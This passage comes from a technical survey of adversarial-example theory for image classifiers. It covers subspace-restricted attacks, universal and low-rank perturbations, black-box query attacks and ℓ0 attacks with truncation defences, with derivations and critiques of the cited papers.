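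These experiments support the claim that robust learning needs more data, but they don't identify the cause. The noise in linear weights is one possible cause. A network may also fail on new images because its architecture or training method favours the wrong features, and changing the size of the training set doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

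## Attacks confined to a random low-dimensional subspace

So far the attacker could move an input in any direction, but many attackers have less freedom. They may control only one of several sensors, or may not know the classifier's weights and have to try directions at random. Suppose an attacker can perturb an input only within a random m-dimensional subspace of the d-dimensional input space, but can choose the best perturbation in that subspace. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) called this semi-random noise in *Robustness of classifiers*. They showed that, against a linear classifier, this restriction makes the smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation about √(d/m) times as long.

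### Why the factor is √(d/m)

The m directions span a subspace V, and the weight vector w is the sum of a part w_V in V and a part perpendicular to V. Any perturbation δ in V is perpendicular to the second part, so w·δ = w_V·δ. The usual ℓ2 argument then applies with w_V in place of w, so restricting the attack to V multiplies the length of the smallest successful perturbation by ‖w‖₂/‖w_V‖₂.

This ratio depends only on the angle between w and V, so we can let V be the span of the first m coordinate axes and pick the direction of w at random, instead of fixing w and picking V at random. If w has length 1, the squares of its d coordinates add up to 1. These squares all have the same distribution, so each averages 1/d, and the first m add up to m/d on average. The length of w_V is then about √(m/d), and the attacker's perturbation has to be about √(d/m) times longer.

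With all d directions, the factor is 1 and the attack is the ordinary one. With a single random direction, the factor is about √d, which matches the earlier result of Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard on random noise. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values, which gives these factors:

| Random directions (m) | Share of all directions | Increase in perturbation length |
|---|---|---|
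| 1 | 0.0007% | 388 times |
| 10 | 0.007% | 123 times |
| 151 | 0.1% | 32 times |
| 1,505 | 1% | 10 times |
| 15,053 | 10% | 3.2 times |
| 150,528 | 100% | none |

An attacker confined to a random subspace with 1% of the input dimensions needs a perturbation only ten times as long as an unrestricted attacker does. Fawzi and colleagues note that such a perturbation may still be too small to see.

### The theorem and its constants

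The argument above uses an average, and some random subspaces contain more of w than others. Theorem 1 of Fawzi and colleagues limits this variation for a linear classifier with L classes. Let r* be the smallest perturbation that changes the classifier's answer, and r_V the smallest one within V. For any γ > 0, with probability greater than 1 − 2(L + 1)γ,

√ζ₁ · √(d/m) ≤ ‖r_V‖₂ / ‖r*‖₂ ≤ √ζ₂ · √(d/m),

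where

1/ζ₁ = 1 + 2√(ln(1/γ)/m) + 2 ln(1/γ)/m,

1/ζ₂ = the larger of γ^(2/m)/e and 1 − √(2(1 − γ^(2/m))).

Neither constant depends on d, and both approach 1 as m grows. Only the lower bound depends on the number of classes, because it requires that V not be unusually well placed for reaching any class, while the upper bound requires only that V not be badly placed for reaching the nearest one.

The standard version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, has 1,000 classes. With d = 150,528, m = 1,505 and γ = 0.000005, the probability is about 99%, and √ζ₁ and √ζ₂ are 0.91 and 1.10, so the factor lies between 9.1 and 11.0. In practice it varies less than this, because the length of w_V typically differs by only about 2% between random subspaces of this size.

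The size of the perturbation needed to change the classification is much less predictable along a single random direction. With two classes, half of all directions require a perturbation more than 1.5√d times the distance to the decision boundary, and one in twenty requires more than 16√d times that distance because it is almost perpendicular to w.

### From distance to fooling rate

The attacker can change the classifier's answer on an input exactly when the input's distance from the boundary is at most ε‖w_V‖₂/‖w‖₂. If F(t) is the share of inputs within a distance t of the boundary, then

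fooling rate ≈ F(ε√(m/d)).

Restricting the directions thus has the same effect as reducing the budget. Chuan Guo proved a version of this for half-spaces, the regions on either side of a linear boundary, in a 2020 doctoral thesis at Cornell. *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert, 2022) restates it with a short proof. For inputs on one side of the boundary and any t between 0 and √(m/d), the fooling rate is at least F((√(m/d) − t)ε) with probability at least 1 − 2e^(−t²d/2). With 1% of 150,528 directions and a probability of 99%, t is 0.0084, so the attack is at least as strong as an unrestricted one with 9.2% of the budget. With one direction, the bound on the probability is negative for every allowed t, so the result gives no information.

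The effect on the fooling rate depends heavily on the margins. In the earlier Gaussian example with 1,000 coordinates of mean 0.1, the distances from the boundary average 3.16 with a standard deviation of about 1. Suppose the ℓ2 budget is 5, or 16% of a typical input's length.

| Random directions | Equivalent unrestricted budget | Fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5 | 97% |
| 500 | 3.5 | 65% |
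| 250 | 2.5 | 25% |
| 100 | 1.6 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.4% |

To fool half of the inputs with only 10 directions, the attacker would need perturbations of length up to about 32, the length of a typical input. So the attacker can tolerate a tenfold increase only if inputs are very close to the boundary relative to their length.

Dohmatob and colleagues consider data where the typical input's length grows as √d while its margin stays about the same. An attack confined to about √d random directions can then succeed with a perturbation shorter than the input by a factor of about d^(1/4). Ignoring constants, an attack on a photograph with 150,528 values would need 388 directions and a perturbation about 5% as long as the input.

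### When the boundary curves

A network's decision boundary can bend, and this matters more when the attacker has fewer directions, because the attacker then has to move farther sideways to reach it. An attacker restricted to V usually can't take the shortest route to the boundary. The most direct path within V makes an angle with that route whose cosine is about √(m/d), so the angle is about 84 degrees when m is 1% of d. To move a distance D toward the boundary, the attacker also moves about D√(d/m) sideways.

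A boundary with radius of curvature R curves away from its tangent plane by about s²/(2R) at a sideways distance s. Here s is about D√(d/m), so the gap is about D²d/(2mR). This is small compared with D only if D/R is small compared with m/d. For a given D, halving the number of directions m therefore halves the largest curvature at which the √(d/m) law still works.

A spherical boundary illustrates the effect of too much curvature. Suppose one class occupies a ball of radius R, and the attacker wants to move an input into it from a distance D outside. A perturbation within V can remove only the part of the input's offset from the centre that lies in V, which accounts for about m/d of the offset's squared length. The attacker can therefore reach the ball only if D is at most about Rm/(2d), however long the perturbation. If m is 1% of d, this limit is 0.5% of R. An input at the limit needs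 a perturbation twice as long as the flat-boundary formula predicts.

Curvature can also help the attacker. If the input is at the centre of a ball-shaped decision region, the boundary is equally far away in every direction, so an attacker limited to one random direction needs no larger a perturbation than one who can use all d dimensions.

To define the curvature of the boundary between two classes, Fawzi and colleagues take each boundary point, find the largest ball on each side that touches the boundary there without crossing it, and keep the smaller of the two radii. The curvature κ is 1 divided by the smallest radius anywhere on the boundary. A flat boundary between two half-spaces has κ = 0, because balls of any size fit. κ also depends on how narrow a region is. If one class fills a flat slab of thickness h, κ is 2/h even though neither face bends.

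Their result for curved boundaries requires that

κD ≤ 0.2m / (ζ₂d)

for the boundary with every class near enough to matter, where D is the input's distance from that boundary. The perturbation is then between 0.875√ζ₁ and 1.45√ζ₂ times √(d/m) as long as the unrestricted one, with probability greater than 1 − 4(L + 2)γ. Setting ζ₂ to 1, the radius must be at least 500 times the distance D for 1% of the directions and 5,000 times for 0.1%. The condition covers each pair of classes separately, because the corners where three classes meet have infinite curvature even for a linear classifier.

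### Tests on image networks

Fawzi and colleagues tested the law on LeNet, a small convolutional network, and on two larger ones, VGG-F and VGG-19. For each network, they took 1,000 images and searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the network's answer, first with no restriction on direction and then within a new random subspace for each image. The table gives the average ratio of the restricted perturbation's length to the unrestricted one's, divided by √(d/m), so 1.00 means perfect agreement with the law.

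| Network and images | m/d = 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.01 | 1.05 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.10 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 1.04 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 1.03 | 1.04 |

The agreement is much closer than the theorem for curved boundaries guarantees. Individual results varied more on small images. At m/d = 1/100, the standard deviation was 0.34 for MNIST, where V has only about eight dimensions, and 0.06 for VGG-F. With eight dimensions, even a two-class linear classifier would average 1.11, because a few badly placed subspaces raise the mean. This effect is negligible at ImageNet's 1,500 dimensions, so the 4% excess there must come from something else, such as slight curvature or an imperfect search.

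In another demonstration, the attacker could only add copies of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" to a photograph, at various positions, sizes and intensities. These patterns spanned about 1/228 of the dimensions, for which the law predicts a factor of 15. The altered photograph looked the same as the original, but the network labelled it a pineapple. The patterns weren't a random subspace, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

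The close fit suggests that the boundaries near these images are fairly flat. Fawzi and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries and found little curvature except where several classes met. The curvature they estimated from some of these slices was low enough to satisfy their condition even at m/d = 1/1,000. But a boundary that looks straight in a few slices may bend in others, and they didn't estimate κ itself because that is difficult in high dimensions.

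#### A later test, and other norms

These experiments date from 2016. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023), Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues tested ResNet-50, a deeper network, on 10,000 ImageNet images, along with smaller networks on CIFAR-10 and MNIST. They measured how often projected gradient descent caused an error when it could change only a random set of pixel values. For ℓ2 attacks, they plotted the success rate against ε√(m/d), and the curves for different values of m almost coincided, as the law predicts. On MNIST, they got similar results with subspaces in uniformly random directions. ResNet-50 dates from 2015, and neither group tested transformers, which many current image models use.

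Godfrey and colleagues also derived the corresponding law for other norms. If an attacker can change only m of the d coordinates, the dual norm includes only the weights on those coordinates. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and a random 1% of the coordinates contributes about 1% of that sum. The required budget therefore grows by a factor of d/m instead of √(d/m). If an unrestricted attack needs to change each pixel value by 1 of 255 brightness steps, an attack limited to 1% of the coordinates needs about 100 steps. The ResNet-50 experiments also agreed with this scaling.

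Under an ℓ1 budget, only the largest absolute weight matters, and a random subset of coordinates usually contains a weight nearly as large. If the weights are normally distributed, the estimate by Godfrey and colleagues implies that an attack on 1% of 150,528 coordinates needs a budget only about 30% larger than an attack on all of them. In their experiments, this estimate fitted less well than the laws for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, possibly in part because their ℓ1 attack was not the strongest.

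They suggest using the law to assess systems in which an attacker controls only some of the inputs. Someone who controls 50 of 500 inputs with an ℓ2 budget of ε should succeed about as often as an unrestricted attacker with a budget of 0.32ε. This assumes that the 50 inputs are typical. If the classifier relies mainly on those 50, the estimate will greatly understate how often the attack succeeds.

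### Attacks that search by trial and error

Random directions are especially useful to an attacker who can query a classifier but can't see its weights. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Guo, Gardner and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimBA, which needs only the classifier's output probabilities. SimBA picks one colour value of one pixel at random and adds 0.2 to it, on a scale from 0 to 1. If this lowers the probability of the true class, SimBA keeps the change. Otherwise it tries subtracting 0.2, then moves to another value. Against a ResNet-50, it succeeded on 98.6% of 1,000 correctly classified ImageNet photographs, with an average of 1,665 queries and an average perturbation length of 3.98.

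Dohmatob and colleagues cite this result as an attack on as few as 1,665 random coordinates. But in the paper by Guo and colleagues, 1,665 is the number of queries, and the attack changes fewer coordinates than that. They report 1.4 to 1.5 queries per update, so 1,665 queries allow at most about 1,200 updates. The perturbation length of 3.98 suggests only about 400 changes, since each change of 0.2 adds 0.04 to the squared length. By either estimate, SimBA typically changes less than 1% of the 150,528 values.

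This result fits the idea that a small random subspace is enough, but it doesn't test the √(d/m) law. SimBA keeps adding coordinates until it succeeds or reaches its limit of 10,000 rounds, so 98.6% isn't the fooling rate of a subspace with a fixed number of dimensions. SimBA also changes every coordinate by the same amount, whereas the best ℓ2 attack changes each in proportion to its weight. On a linear classifier with normally distributed weights, equal changes make the perturbation about 25% longer. Guo and colleagues don't report the photographs' unrestricted distances to the boundary, so there is nothing to compare with 3.98.

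The law explains why SimBA needs more queries to find a shorter perturbation. On a linear classifier, T changes of size s shift the score in proportion to sT, while the perturbation has length s√T. To reach the boundary with a perturbation half as long, the attacker must change four times as many coordinates, which takes about four times as many queries.

ResNet-50 behaved only partly like a linear classifier in this respect. Guo and colleagues found that the average drop in the true class's probability was almost proportional to the step size. But adding or subtracting a step lowered the probability for only 73% of the pixel values they sampled, whereas on a linear classifier one of the two always lowers it unless the weight is zero. For smooth, low-frequency patterns spread across the image, the figure was 98%. A version of SimBA that searched these patterns needed only 1,283 queries on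 average and produced perturbations with an average length of 3.06, but it failed on slightly more images than the version that searched pixels.

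## Attacks confined to a few chosen directions

An attacker who can choose the directions needs far fewer than one who draws them at random. One direction is enough against a linear classifier, because the strongest ℓ2 attack on every input runs along the weight vector w. In the Gaussian example where 100 random directions gave a fooling rate of 6%, w alone gives 97%, the same rate as all 1,000 directions together.

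A deep network's gradient changes from input to input, so no single direction is best for all of them. But if the gradients at different inputs have enough in common, a few well-chosen directions can still work on most inputs.

### Viable subspaces

Dohmatob and colleagues judge a set of directions by how much it overlaps with the classifier's gradients. Let η(x) be the gradient of the score at x, scaled to length 1, and let V be the subspace that the directions span. The overlap at x is the length of η(x)'s projection onto V, which is 1 if V contains the gradient and 0 if the gradient is perpendicular to V. For an attacker who wants to move inputs from + to −, the subspace is (α, δ)-viable if the overlap is at least α on all but a share δ of the inputs that the classifier labels +. Attacks from − to + work the same way.

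For a linear classifier, the line along w is (1, 0)-viable. By the √(d/m) law, a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions has an overlap of only about 0.1 with most gradients, so random subspaces have to be large for attacks to work well. Godfrey and colleagues found that attacks became much less successful when limited to fewer than about 10% of the dimensions.

The span of all the gradients is (1, 0)-viable for any classifier. This span may be the whole input space, but in some networks it is much smaller. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. In a network of such units, every gradient is a weighted sum of the first layer's weight vectors, so if the first layer has 100 units, the gradients span at most 100 dimensions, however many coordinates the input has.

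### Finding the directions from the gradients

To find a viable subspace with m dimensions, an attacker can collect the gradient directions η(x) at many inputs x and average the matrices η(x)η(x)ᵀ. The eigenvalues of this average sum to 1 because every η(x) has length 1. Let V be the span of the m eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and let s be the sum of those eigenvalues. The squared overlap between η(x) and V, averaged over the inputs, equals s, and no other m-dimensional subspace has a higher average.

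A high average doesn't yet show that the overlap is high on most inputs. Markov's inequality fills the gap: a quantity that is never negative can exceed t times its average on at most a share 1/t of the inputs. One minus the squared overlap is never negative, and its average is 1 − s. Wherever the overlap is below α, this quantity is above 1 − α². So the share of inputs with an overlap below α is at most

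δ = (1 − s) / (1 − α²).

If the leading eigenvalues add up to 0.9, for example, at most 13% of inputs have an overlap below 0.5.

Dohmatob and colleagues call the matrix in their theorem a covariance matrix, which would normally mean that the average gradient direction has been subtracted first. Their proof uses the matrix without this subtraction. For a linear classifier, η(x) is the same at every input, so subtracting the average would leave a matrix of zeros, and the theorem would give no information about this easiest case. Without the subtraction, the first eigenvector is w and its eigenvalue is 1.

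Centring can also pick the wrong direction. Suppose the gradient direction is (0.9, 0.44) at half of the inputs and (0.9, −0.44) at the other half. The uncentred matrix has its largest eigenvalue, 0.81, along the first coordinate, where the overlap is 0.9 at every input. Centring removes the first coordinate, so the leading eigenvector points along the second, where the overlap is only 0.44. The bound still holds for a centred matrix, because subtracting the average can only lower s, but it may be much weaker. Dohmatob and colleagues describe the centred version in their experiments.

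### From overlap to fooling rate

If the score is linear, an attacker confined to V can reach the boundary exactly when the margin is at most αε, where α is the overlap. If the score is nonlinear, the gradient at the starting point doesn't determine how far the attacker must move, so Dohmatob and colleagues limit how much the gradient can change.

Their first condition is that the gradient is Lipschitz: between any two points, it changes by at most L times the distance. Suppose the part of the gradient that lies in V has length p, and the attacker moves a distance ε against it. The score then falls by at least

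pε − Lε²/2.

The first term is the fall that a linear score would show, and the second is the most that curvature can take back. When ε is at most p/L, the second term is at most half of the first, so the score falls by at least pε/2. This is enough to reach the boundary if the margin is at most αε/2. Let γ be the share of inputs where the gradient is shorter than some length β. Then

fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ αε/2) − δ − γ, for ε ≤ αβ/L.

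For a random subspace, the result applies to the average fooling rate over all choices of V.

Suppose the gradient has length at least 1 everywhere and changes by at most 0.1 per unit of distance, and the subspace has an overlap of 0.5. The theorem then covers budgets up to 5. At a budget of 5, every input with a margin up to 1.25 is vulnerable, compared with 2.5 for a linear score. The limit on the budget ε is necessary because an attacker confined to V may miss the target region at any budget, as in the earlier example of a spherical boundary.

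A convex score, whose graph never dips below its tangents, also has an upper bound. A perturbation within V can't lower such a score by more than the linear prediction. If the overlap is at most α̃ at every input, then

fooling rate ≤ P(margin ≤ α̃ε).

When the overlap is the same everywhere, the lower and upper bounds differ only by a factor of two in the budget. For a linear score, the upper bound is exact. The lower bound still includes its factor of ½, even though a linear score has no curvature to allow for. A trained network's score is generally not convex, so attacks on it can exceed the upper bound.

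#### Nearly constant gradients

The Lipschitz condition covers networks with bounded weights and smooth activation functions such as tanh. A ReLU network fails it, because the gradient jumps wherever a unit switches on or off. For such networks, Dohmatob and colleagues assume instead that the gradient changes by at most θ within a distance R of each input. Each unit of distance then lowers the score by at least p − θ, which gives

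fooling rate ≥ P(margin ≤ (α − θ/β)ε) − δ − γ, for ε ≤ R.

If the gradient has length 1 and varies by up to 0.1, a subspace with an overlap of 0.5 has a factor of 0.4, almost as good as the 0.5 it would have against a linear score. A random subspace with an overlap of 0.1 has a factor of zero, so the theorem gives no information about it. The less a subspace overlaps with the gradients, the more nearly constant the gradients have to be for the theorem to be informative.

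The factor in this theorem is 1 − θ/(αβ) in the July 2022 version of the paper by Dohmatob and colleagues, and α − θ/β in the version published in 2023. A half-space shows that the earlier factor is wrong. The gradient is constant for a half-space, so θ is zero and the earlier factor is 1 whatever the overlap. An input at distance 1 from the boundary would then need a budget of only 1, even in a subspace with an overlap of 0.1. It actually needs a budget of 10, as the published factor gives. Both versions test the theorem on a half-space, but only with V along w, where the overlap is 1 and the two factors agree.

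Dohmatob and colleagues apply the theorem to ReLU networks with random weights in every layer but the last, whose gradients become nearly constant as the layers get wider. For two layers, the result requires the smallest width to be at least a constant times the 80th power of the logarithm of the largest. If the constant is 1, that takes layers of about 10²¹⁶ units, so the result describes a limit, not any network that could exist. A second result covers two-layer networks whose weights hardly change during training. Dohmatob and colleagues say they can't yet extend the theory to fully trained networks.

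### Universal perturbations

In the extreme case, the attacker can use only one direction. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues showed in 2017 that adding one fixed vector, called a universal perturbation, could make a network misclassify many images. In 2018, Khrulkov and Oseledets computed such vectors from the leading eigenvector of the uncentred gradient matrix. Dohmatob and colleagues report that this method achieved state-of-the-art results on various models and datasets.

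Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also proved lower bounds on the fooling rate of universal perturbations under conditions on the decision boundary's curvature. Dohmatob and colleagues object that these conditions are hard to check in practice because they refer to each input's nearest boundary point. Their own bounds use only margins and gradients, which anyone with access to the network can measure on held-out data.

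They treat a universal perturbation as a viable subspace with one dimension. This gives the attacker slightly too much freedom, because their fooling rate lets the attacker choose the sign and length of the step separately for each input. In the example with gradient directions (0.9, ±0.44), a step along the second coordinate lowers the score at half of the inputs and raises it at the other half. An attacker who can choose the sign for each input may succeed on all of them, but one fixed vector along that coordinate can't.

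The eigenvalue bound is useful for a single direction only if one eigenvalue is a large share of the total. Suppose the largest eigenvalue in 784 dimensions is 0.05 and the others share the remaining 0.95 equally. The largest is about 40 times as big as any other, but the theorem guarantees an overlap of at least 0.1 on only 4% of inputs.

#### When one class fills a bounded region

The July 2022 version also contains a theorem on universal perturbations that does not use gradients. It applies when the inputs labelled + evenly fill a compact region (one that is bounded and includes its edge) and everything outside the region is labelled −.

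The proof starts with a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions. Adding a fixed vector of length ε shifts the ball, and the inputs that keep their label are those that land in the intersection of the shifted and unshifted balls. This lens-shaped intersection fits inside a ball of radius √(1 − ε²/4). Its share of the volume is therefore at most (1 − ε²/4)^(d/2), which is at most e^(−ε²d/8), so

fooling rate ≥ 1 − e^(−ε²d/8).

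For an MNIST image (d = 784) and ε = 0.2, the exponent is 3.92 and the bound is 98%. The exact value is the probability that a random point in the ball lies within ε/2 of the plane that passes through the centre and is perpendicular to the perturbation.

| Length of the perturbation | Lower bound | Exact fooling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 22% | 52% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 84% |
| 0.2 | 98% | 99.5% |

The paper also gives a sharper formula for larger budgets. At ε = 0.2, the formula yields 99.6%, slightly more than the exact rate, so it can't be a valid lower bound as printed.

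Every direction works equally well, so the attacker needs to know only the shape of the classifier's region. In 784 dimensions, a fixed direction is almost perpendicular to almost every input. A step of 0.2 therefore takes an input at distance 1 from the centre to a distance of about √1.04, or 1.02, which is outside the ball.

The paper's claim that the necessary perturbation is √d times shorter than a typical input holds only up to a constant. At a length of exactly 1/√d, or 0.036 here, the fooling rate is about 38%. Under the paper's bound, a rate of 98% requires 5.6 times that length.

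Dohmatob and colleagues extend the result to other shapes with the Riesz–Sobolev rearrangement inequality. It implies that, among regions of a given volume, a ball has the largest average overlap with a copy of itself shifted in a random direction. On average, then, a random shift moves at least as much of any other region outside its original boundary as it would of the ball, and some direction does at least as well as that average. The bound they state replaces ε with ε/(2R), where R is the radius of the ball with the same volume.

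The result depends mostly on the assumption that the data is evenly spread. In a 784-dimensional ball, 99% of the volume lies within 0.6% of the radius from the surface, so nearly every input is close to the boundary. If the same classifier received inputs at half the radius, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 would change any label. The paper conjectures that a density bounded away from zero throughout the region would be enough, but images don't satisfy that condition either.

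The theorem's compactness assumption is also restrictive. It excludes linear classifiers, because a half-space is unbounded, and it excludes the ReLU networks in the same paper. Those networks have no constant terms, so doubling an input doubles the score and leaves the label unchanged, and every decision region therefore extends to infinity. The 2023 version of the paper omits this theorem.

### Tests on random networks and LeNet

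Dohmatob and colleagues compared their bounds with attacks on three networks:

- a two-layer ReLU network with 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and random weights;
- the same network with only its output layer trained, on Gaussian inputs whose labels came from a simple linear rule;
- LeNet, the small convolutional network from the earlier tests of random subspaces, fully trained to tell the digits 0 and 8 apart on 20,000 MNIST images.

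They ran projected gradient descent within random subspaces of several sizes and measured how often it changed the network's answer. They repeated this five times to account for the random initial weights. The predicted lower bound came from the margins of the inputs and the expected overlap of a random subspace.

In every case, the measured fooling rate was at least as high as predicted. Any attack gives only a lower bound on the true fooling rate, so the true rate must also be no lower than predicted. The same held for a LeNet trained against attacks, which was slightly harder to fool, and for a larger residual network on CIFAR-10.

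The comparison is less strict than the word "bound" suggests. The prediction uses θ = 0 and infinite R, which treats the gradient as perfectly constant. These values were chosen because they worked in the experiments, not because the variation in the gradient had been measured. The prediction is therefore roughly that of a linear score with the same margins. The tests show that the networks were no harder to fool than their linear approximations, but they don't confirm that the theorem's conditions held.

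The paper is inconsistent about how close its bounds are to the actual fooling rates. The introduction describes them as close, but an appendix says the bounds might be too conservative for exact estimates in random subspaces, because they use only first-order information about the network. The paper plots both curves but gives no figures for the gap.

The test of chosen directions used gradients computed at 1,000 inputs. The leading eigenvector of the matrix built from these gradients served as a universal perturbation on separate test inputs. In each network, the largest eigenvalue was much larger than the others, and the fooling rate rose quickly with the allowed perturbation size, again staying above the prediction. If the gradients were centred as described, an uncentred matrix might have produced a stronger attack.

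### Low-rank perturbations

A network with C classes computes one score for each class. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Low Rank Adaptation for Adversarial Perturbation*, point out that the gradient an attack follows is a combination of the gradients of these scores. Each gradient step therefore lies in a subspace of at most C dimensions. For a network that sorts photographs of 150,528 values into 1,000 classes, that is less than 1% of the dimensions. If the scores are linear near the input, the shortest successful perturbation lies along a single direction, the difference between the gradients of two scores.

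This doesn't yield a viable subspace, because the C directions may differ from input to input. They can also change as the attack moves, so several steps may span more than C dimensions. If the attack replaces each gradient entry by its sign, as is usual under an ℓ∞ budget, a single step can leave the span of the C directions at that input.

Liu and colleagues also looked for low-rank structure in actual perturbations. They used two standard methods to attack 1,000 images per setting, on networks including a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They treated each colour channel as a matrix and measured how much the attack changed its singular values. About 70% of the relative changes were close to zero on ImageNet, and about 80% on CUB-200, a dataset of bird photographs. For an adversarially trained network, the changes clustered even more tightly around zero.

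A perturbation's rank as a matrix does not determine how many directions an attacker needs across many images. A perturbation with the same pattern in every row has rank one, but if each image needs a different pattern, the attacker would still need many directions in total. A perturbation can also leave an image's singular values unchanged without being low-rank. For example, mirroring a 224 by 224 image preserves all its singular values, but the difference between the image and its mirror image can have rank as high as 112.

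Their attack is better evidence that different inputs, and even different networks, share useful directions. They collected gradients from a substitute model on auxiliary data and trained an autoencoder, a type of neural network, to compress them into a smaller space. They then restricted the random search of existing black-box attacks to that space. The restricted attacks consistently succeeded more often and needed fewer queries, even when the substitute model and its data differed substantially from the target's.

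### Directions that have no effect

A subspace can also be useless to an attacker. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, studied perturbations of any size that leave a network's output exactly unchanged. If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix A, adding any δ with Aδ = 0 to that input has no effect on the output. These perturbations form a subspace whose dimension is the number of inputs minus the rank of A. For a two-class linear classifier, this subspace has d − 1 dimensions and consists of every perturbation perpendicular to w.

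For a network with 784 inputs and 100 units in its first layer, the harmless subspace has at least 684 dimensions, and all the gradients lie in the remaining 100 or fewer. Any perturbation is the sum of a harmless part and a part perpendicular to it, and only the perpendicular part affects the output. Two perturbations that differ only in their harmless parts therefore have exactly the same effect, even if one is much larger than the other.

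On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues increased the size of several kinds of perturbation by a factor of 32 and measured the root-mean-square change in the network's output.

| Perturbation | Change at the smallest size | Change at 32 times that size |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 6.2 | 11.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.01 |
| Harmless | below 10⁻¹⁴ | below 10⁻¹⁴ |

The changes in the last row are no larger than rounding errors. The "least harmful" row matters for layers with at least as many outputs as inputs. Such a layer may have no harmless subspace, but some directions can still have very little effect.

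Later layers can make more perturbations harmless. A ReLU unit outputs zero for every negative input, so lowering a negative input further doesn't change the output. Different images switch on different units, so these perturbations depend on the image, and an attacker or defender can't make one list that works for all inputs.

### Changing a few coordinates by any amount

Some attackers can change only a few coordinates of an input, but by any amount. Someone disguising malware, for example, might alter a few of the features a detector reads. The number of changed coordinates is called the ℓ0 norm, although it isn't a true norm. An attacker with an ℓ0 budget of k can choose a different set of k coordinates for each input, so no single k-dimensional subspace contains all the attacks.

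A linear classifier has no protection against an attacker who can change even one coordinate without limit. If coordinate i has a non-zero weight, the attacker can give wᵢxᵢ any value and so produce any answer. The adversarial error is therefore 100% when only one coordinate can be changed (k = 1). *Robust Classification Under ℓ0 Attack for the Gaussian Mixture Model* (Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani, 2021) gives the error as 50%, but by the paper's own definition it is 100%. This argument requires unbounded coordinates. If a pixel must stay between 0 and 1, changing it can shift the score by at most the absolute value of its weight.

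#### Truncation

Delgosha and colleagues restore robustness by discarding extreme values. Their classifier multiplies each coordinate by its weight, sorts the products, removes the k largest and the k smallest, and adds up the rest. This removes any product that an attacker makes enormous, and a changed product remains only if it lies within the range of the unchanged ones. The sum therefore differs from the unattacked score by at most 8k times the largest absolute product in the original input.

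Suppose there are 1,000,000 coordinates, each with a mean of 0.001 and independent noise of variance 1. The best classifier on clean inputs weights them equally and has an error of 15.9%. Against the truncated classifier, the best attack on a + input replaces the k largest products with very negative ones. The classifier discards the replacements and the next k largest products, so it loses the 2k largest original products. The approximate errors are as follows.

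| Coordinates changed | Linear classifier | Truncated classifier |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 1 | 100% | 16.1% |
| 10 | 100% | 18% |
| 100 | 100% | 40% |

Delgosha and colleagues cite a result that piecewise linear classifiers, including ReLU networks, fail completely under ℓ0 attacks. That can't be true of all of them, because sorting numbers and adding some of them up is piecewise linear, and a ReLU network with suitable weights can do this.

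#### The threshold at √d

With a large enough budget, the attacker can defeat every classifier. In the example above, positive values are slightly more common in class +. For a + input, the attacker replaces a few of the positive coordinates with random numbers between −1 and 1, choosing the probability of replacement so that the positive values left unchanged are distributed exactly as in class −. For a − input, the attacker does the same with the negative coordinates. Afterwards the two classes look the same. This takes about 0.8√d changes, or 798 on average in the example, with a standard deviation of 28. A budget of 900 is almost always enough, and no classifier can then do noticeably better than guessing, even though 99.91% of the coordinates are unchanged.

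For equal signals and independent noise, Delgosha and colleagues proved that the transition becomes sharp as d grows. The overall signal stays fixed, so each coordinate's mean shrinks as 1/√d. If k is smaller than √d by a factor that grows as a power of d, the truncated classifier's error approaches the clean error. If k is larger than √d by such a factor, every classifier's error approaches at least 50%. In *Binary Classification Under ℓ0 Attacks for General Noise Distribution* (2022), Delgosha, Hassani and Pedarsani extended this result to many other smooth noise distributions. Their classifier truncates each coordinate's log-likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly its value favours one class over the other.

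Convergence is slow. With a million coordinates, 100 changes are only a tenth of √d but already raise the truncated classifier's error to 40%. The upper bound in the Gaussian paper includes the term 1/√(2 ln d), which alone adds 19 percentage points at that dimension.

#### Uneven signals

If some coordinates carry much more signal than others, the attacker can do the most damage by changing the strongest ones first. The Gaussian classifier by Delgosha and colleagues therefore discards the strongest coordinates before it truncates the rest. In the earlier ℓ∞ example, the best classifier instead kept one strong coordinate and ignored 900 weak ones. The classifiers differ because an ℓ∞ attacker can erase any number of weak signals at once, whereas an ℓ0 attacker can erase only a few signals, however strong they are. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) combines truncation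 with adversarial training and proves that the combination is nearly optimal for Gaussian classes with independent noise.

Discarding strong coordinates lowers accuracy, and the sharp threshold can disappear. In one example from Delgosha and colleagues, the coordinates form groups of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and each group carries an equal part of the squared signal. As the budget k grows, the classifier has to discard one group after another. In the limit of large dimension d, the lowest possible error rises from 15.9% without an attack to 24% when k is d^(1/4), 33% when k is d^(0.4), and 50% when k reaches √d.

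## Data that occupy few of the input dimensions

In this section the data vary in only a few directions, but the attacker can use all of them, unlike the attackers in the last two sections, who could use only some. Training may leave arbitrary weights in the directions where the data don't vary, and the attacker can exploit those weights.

### Weights that training never changes

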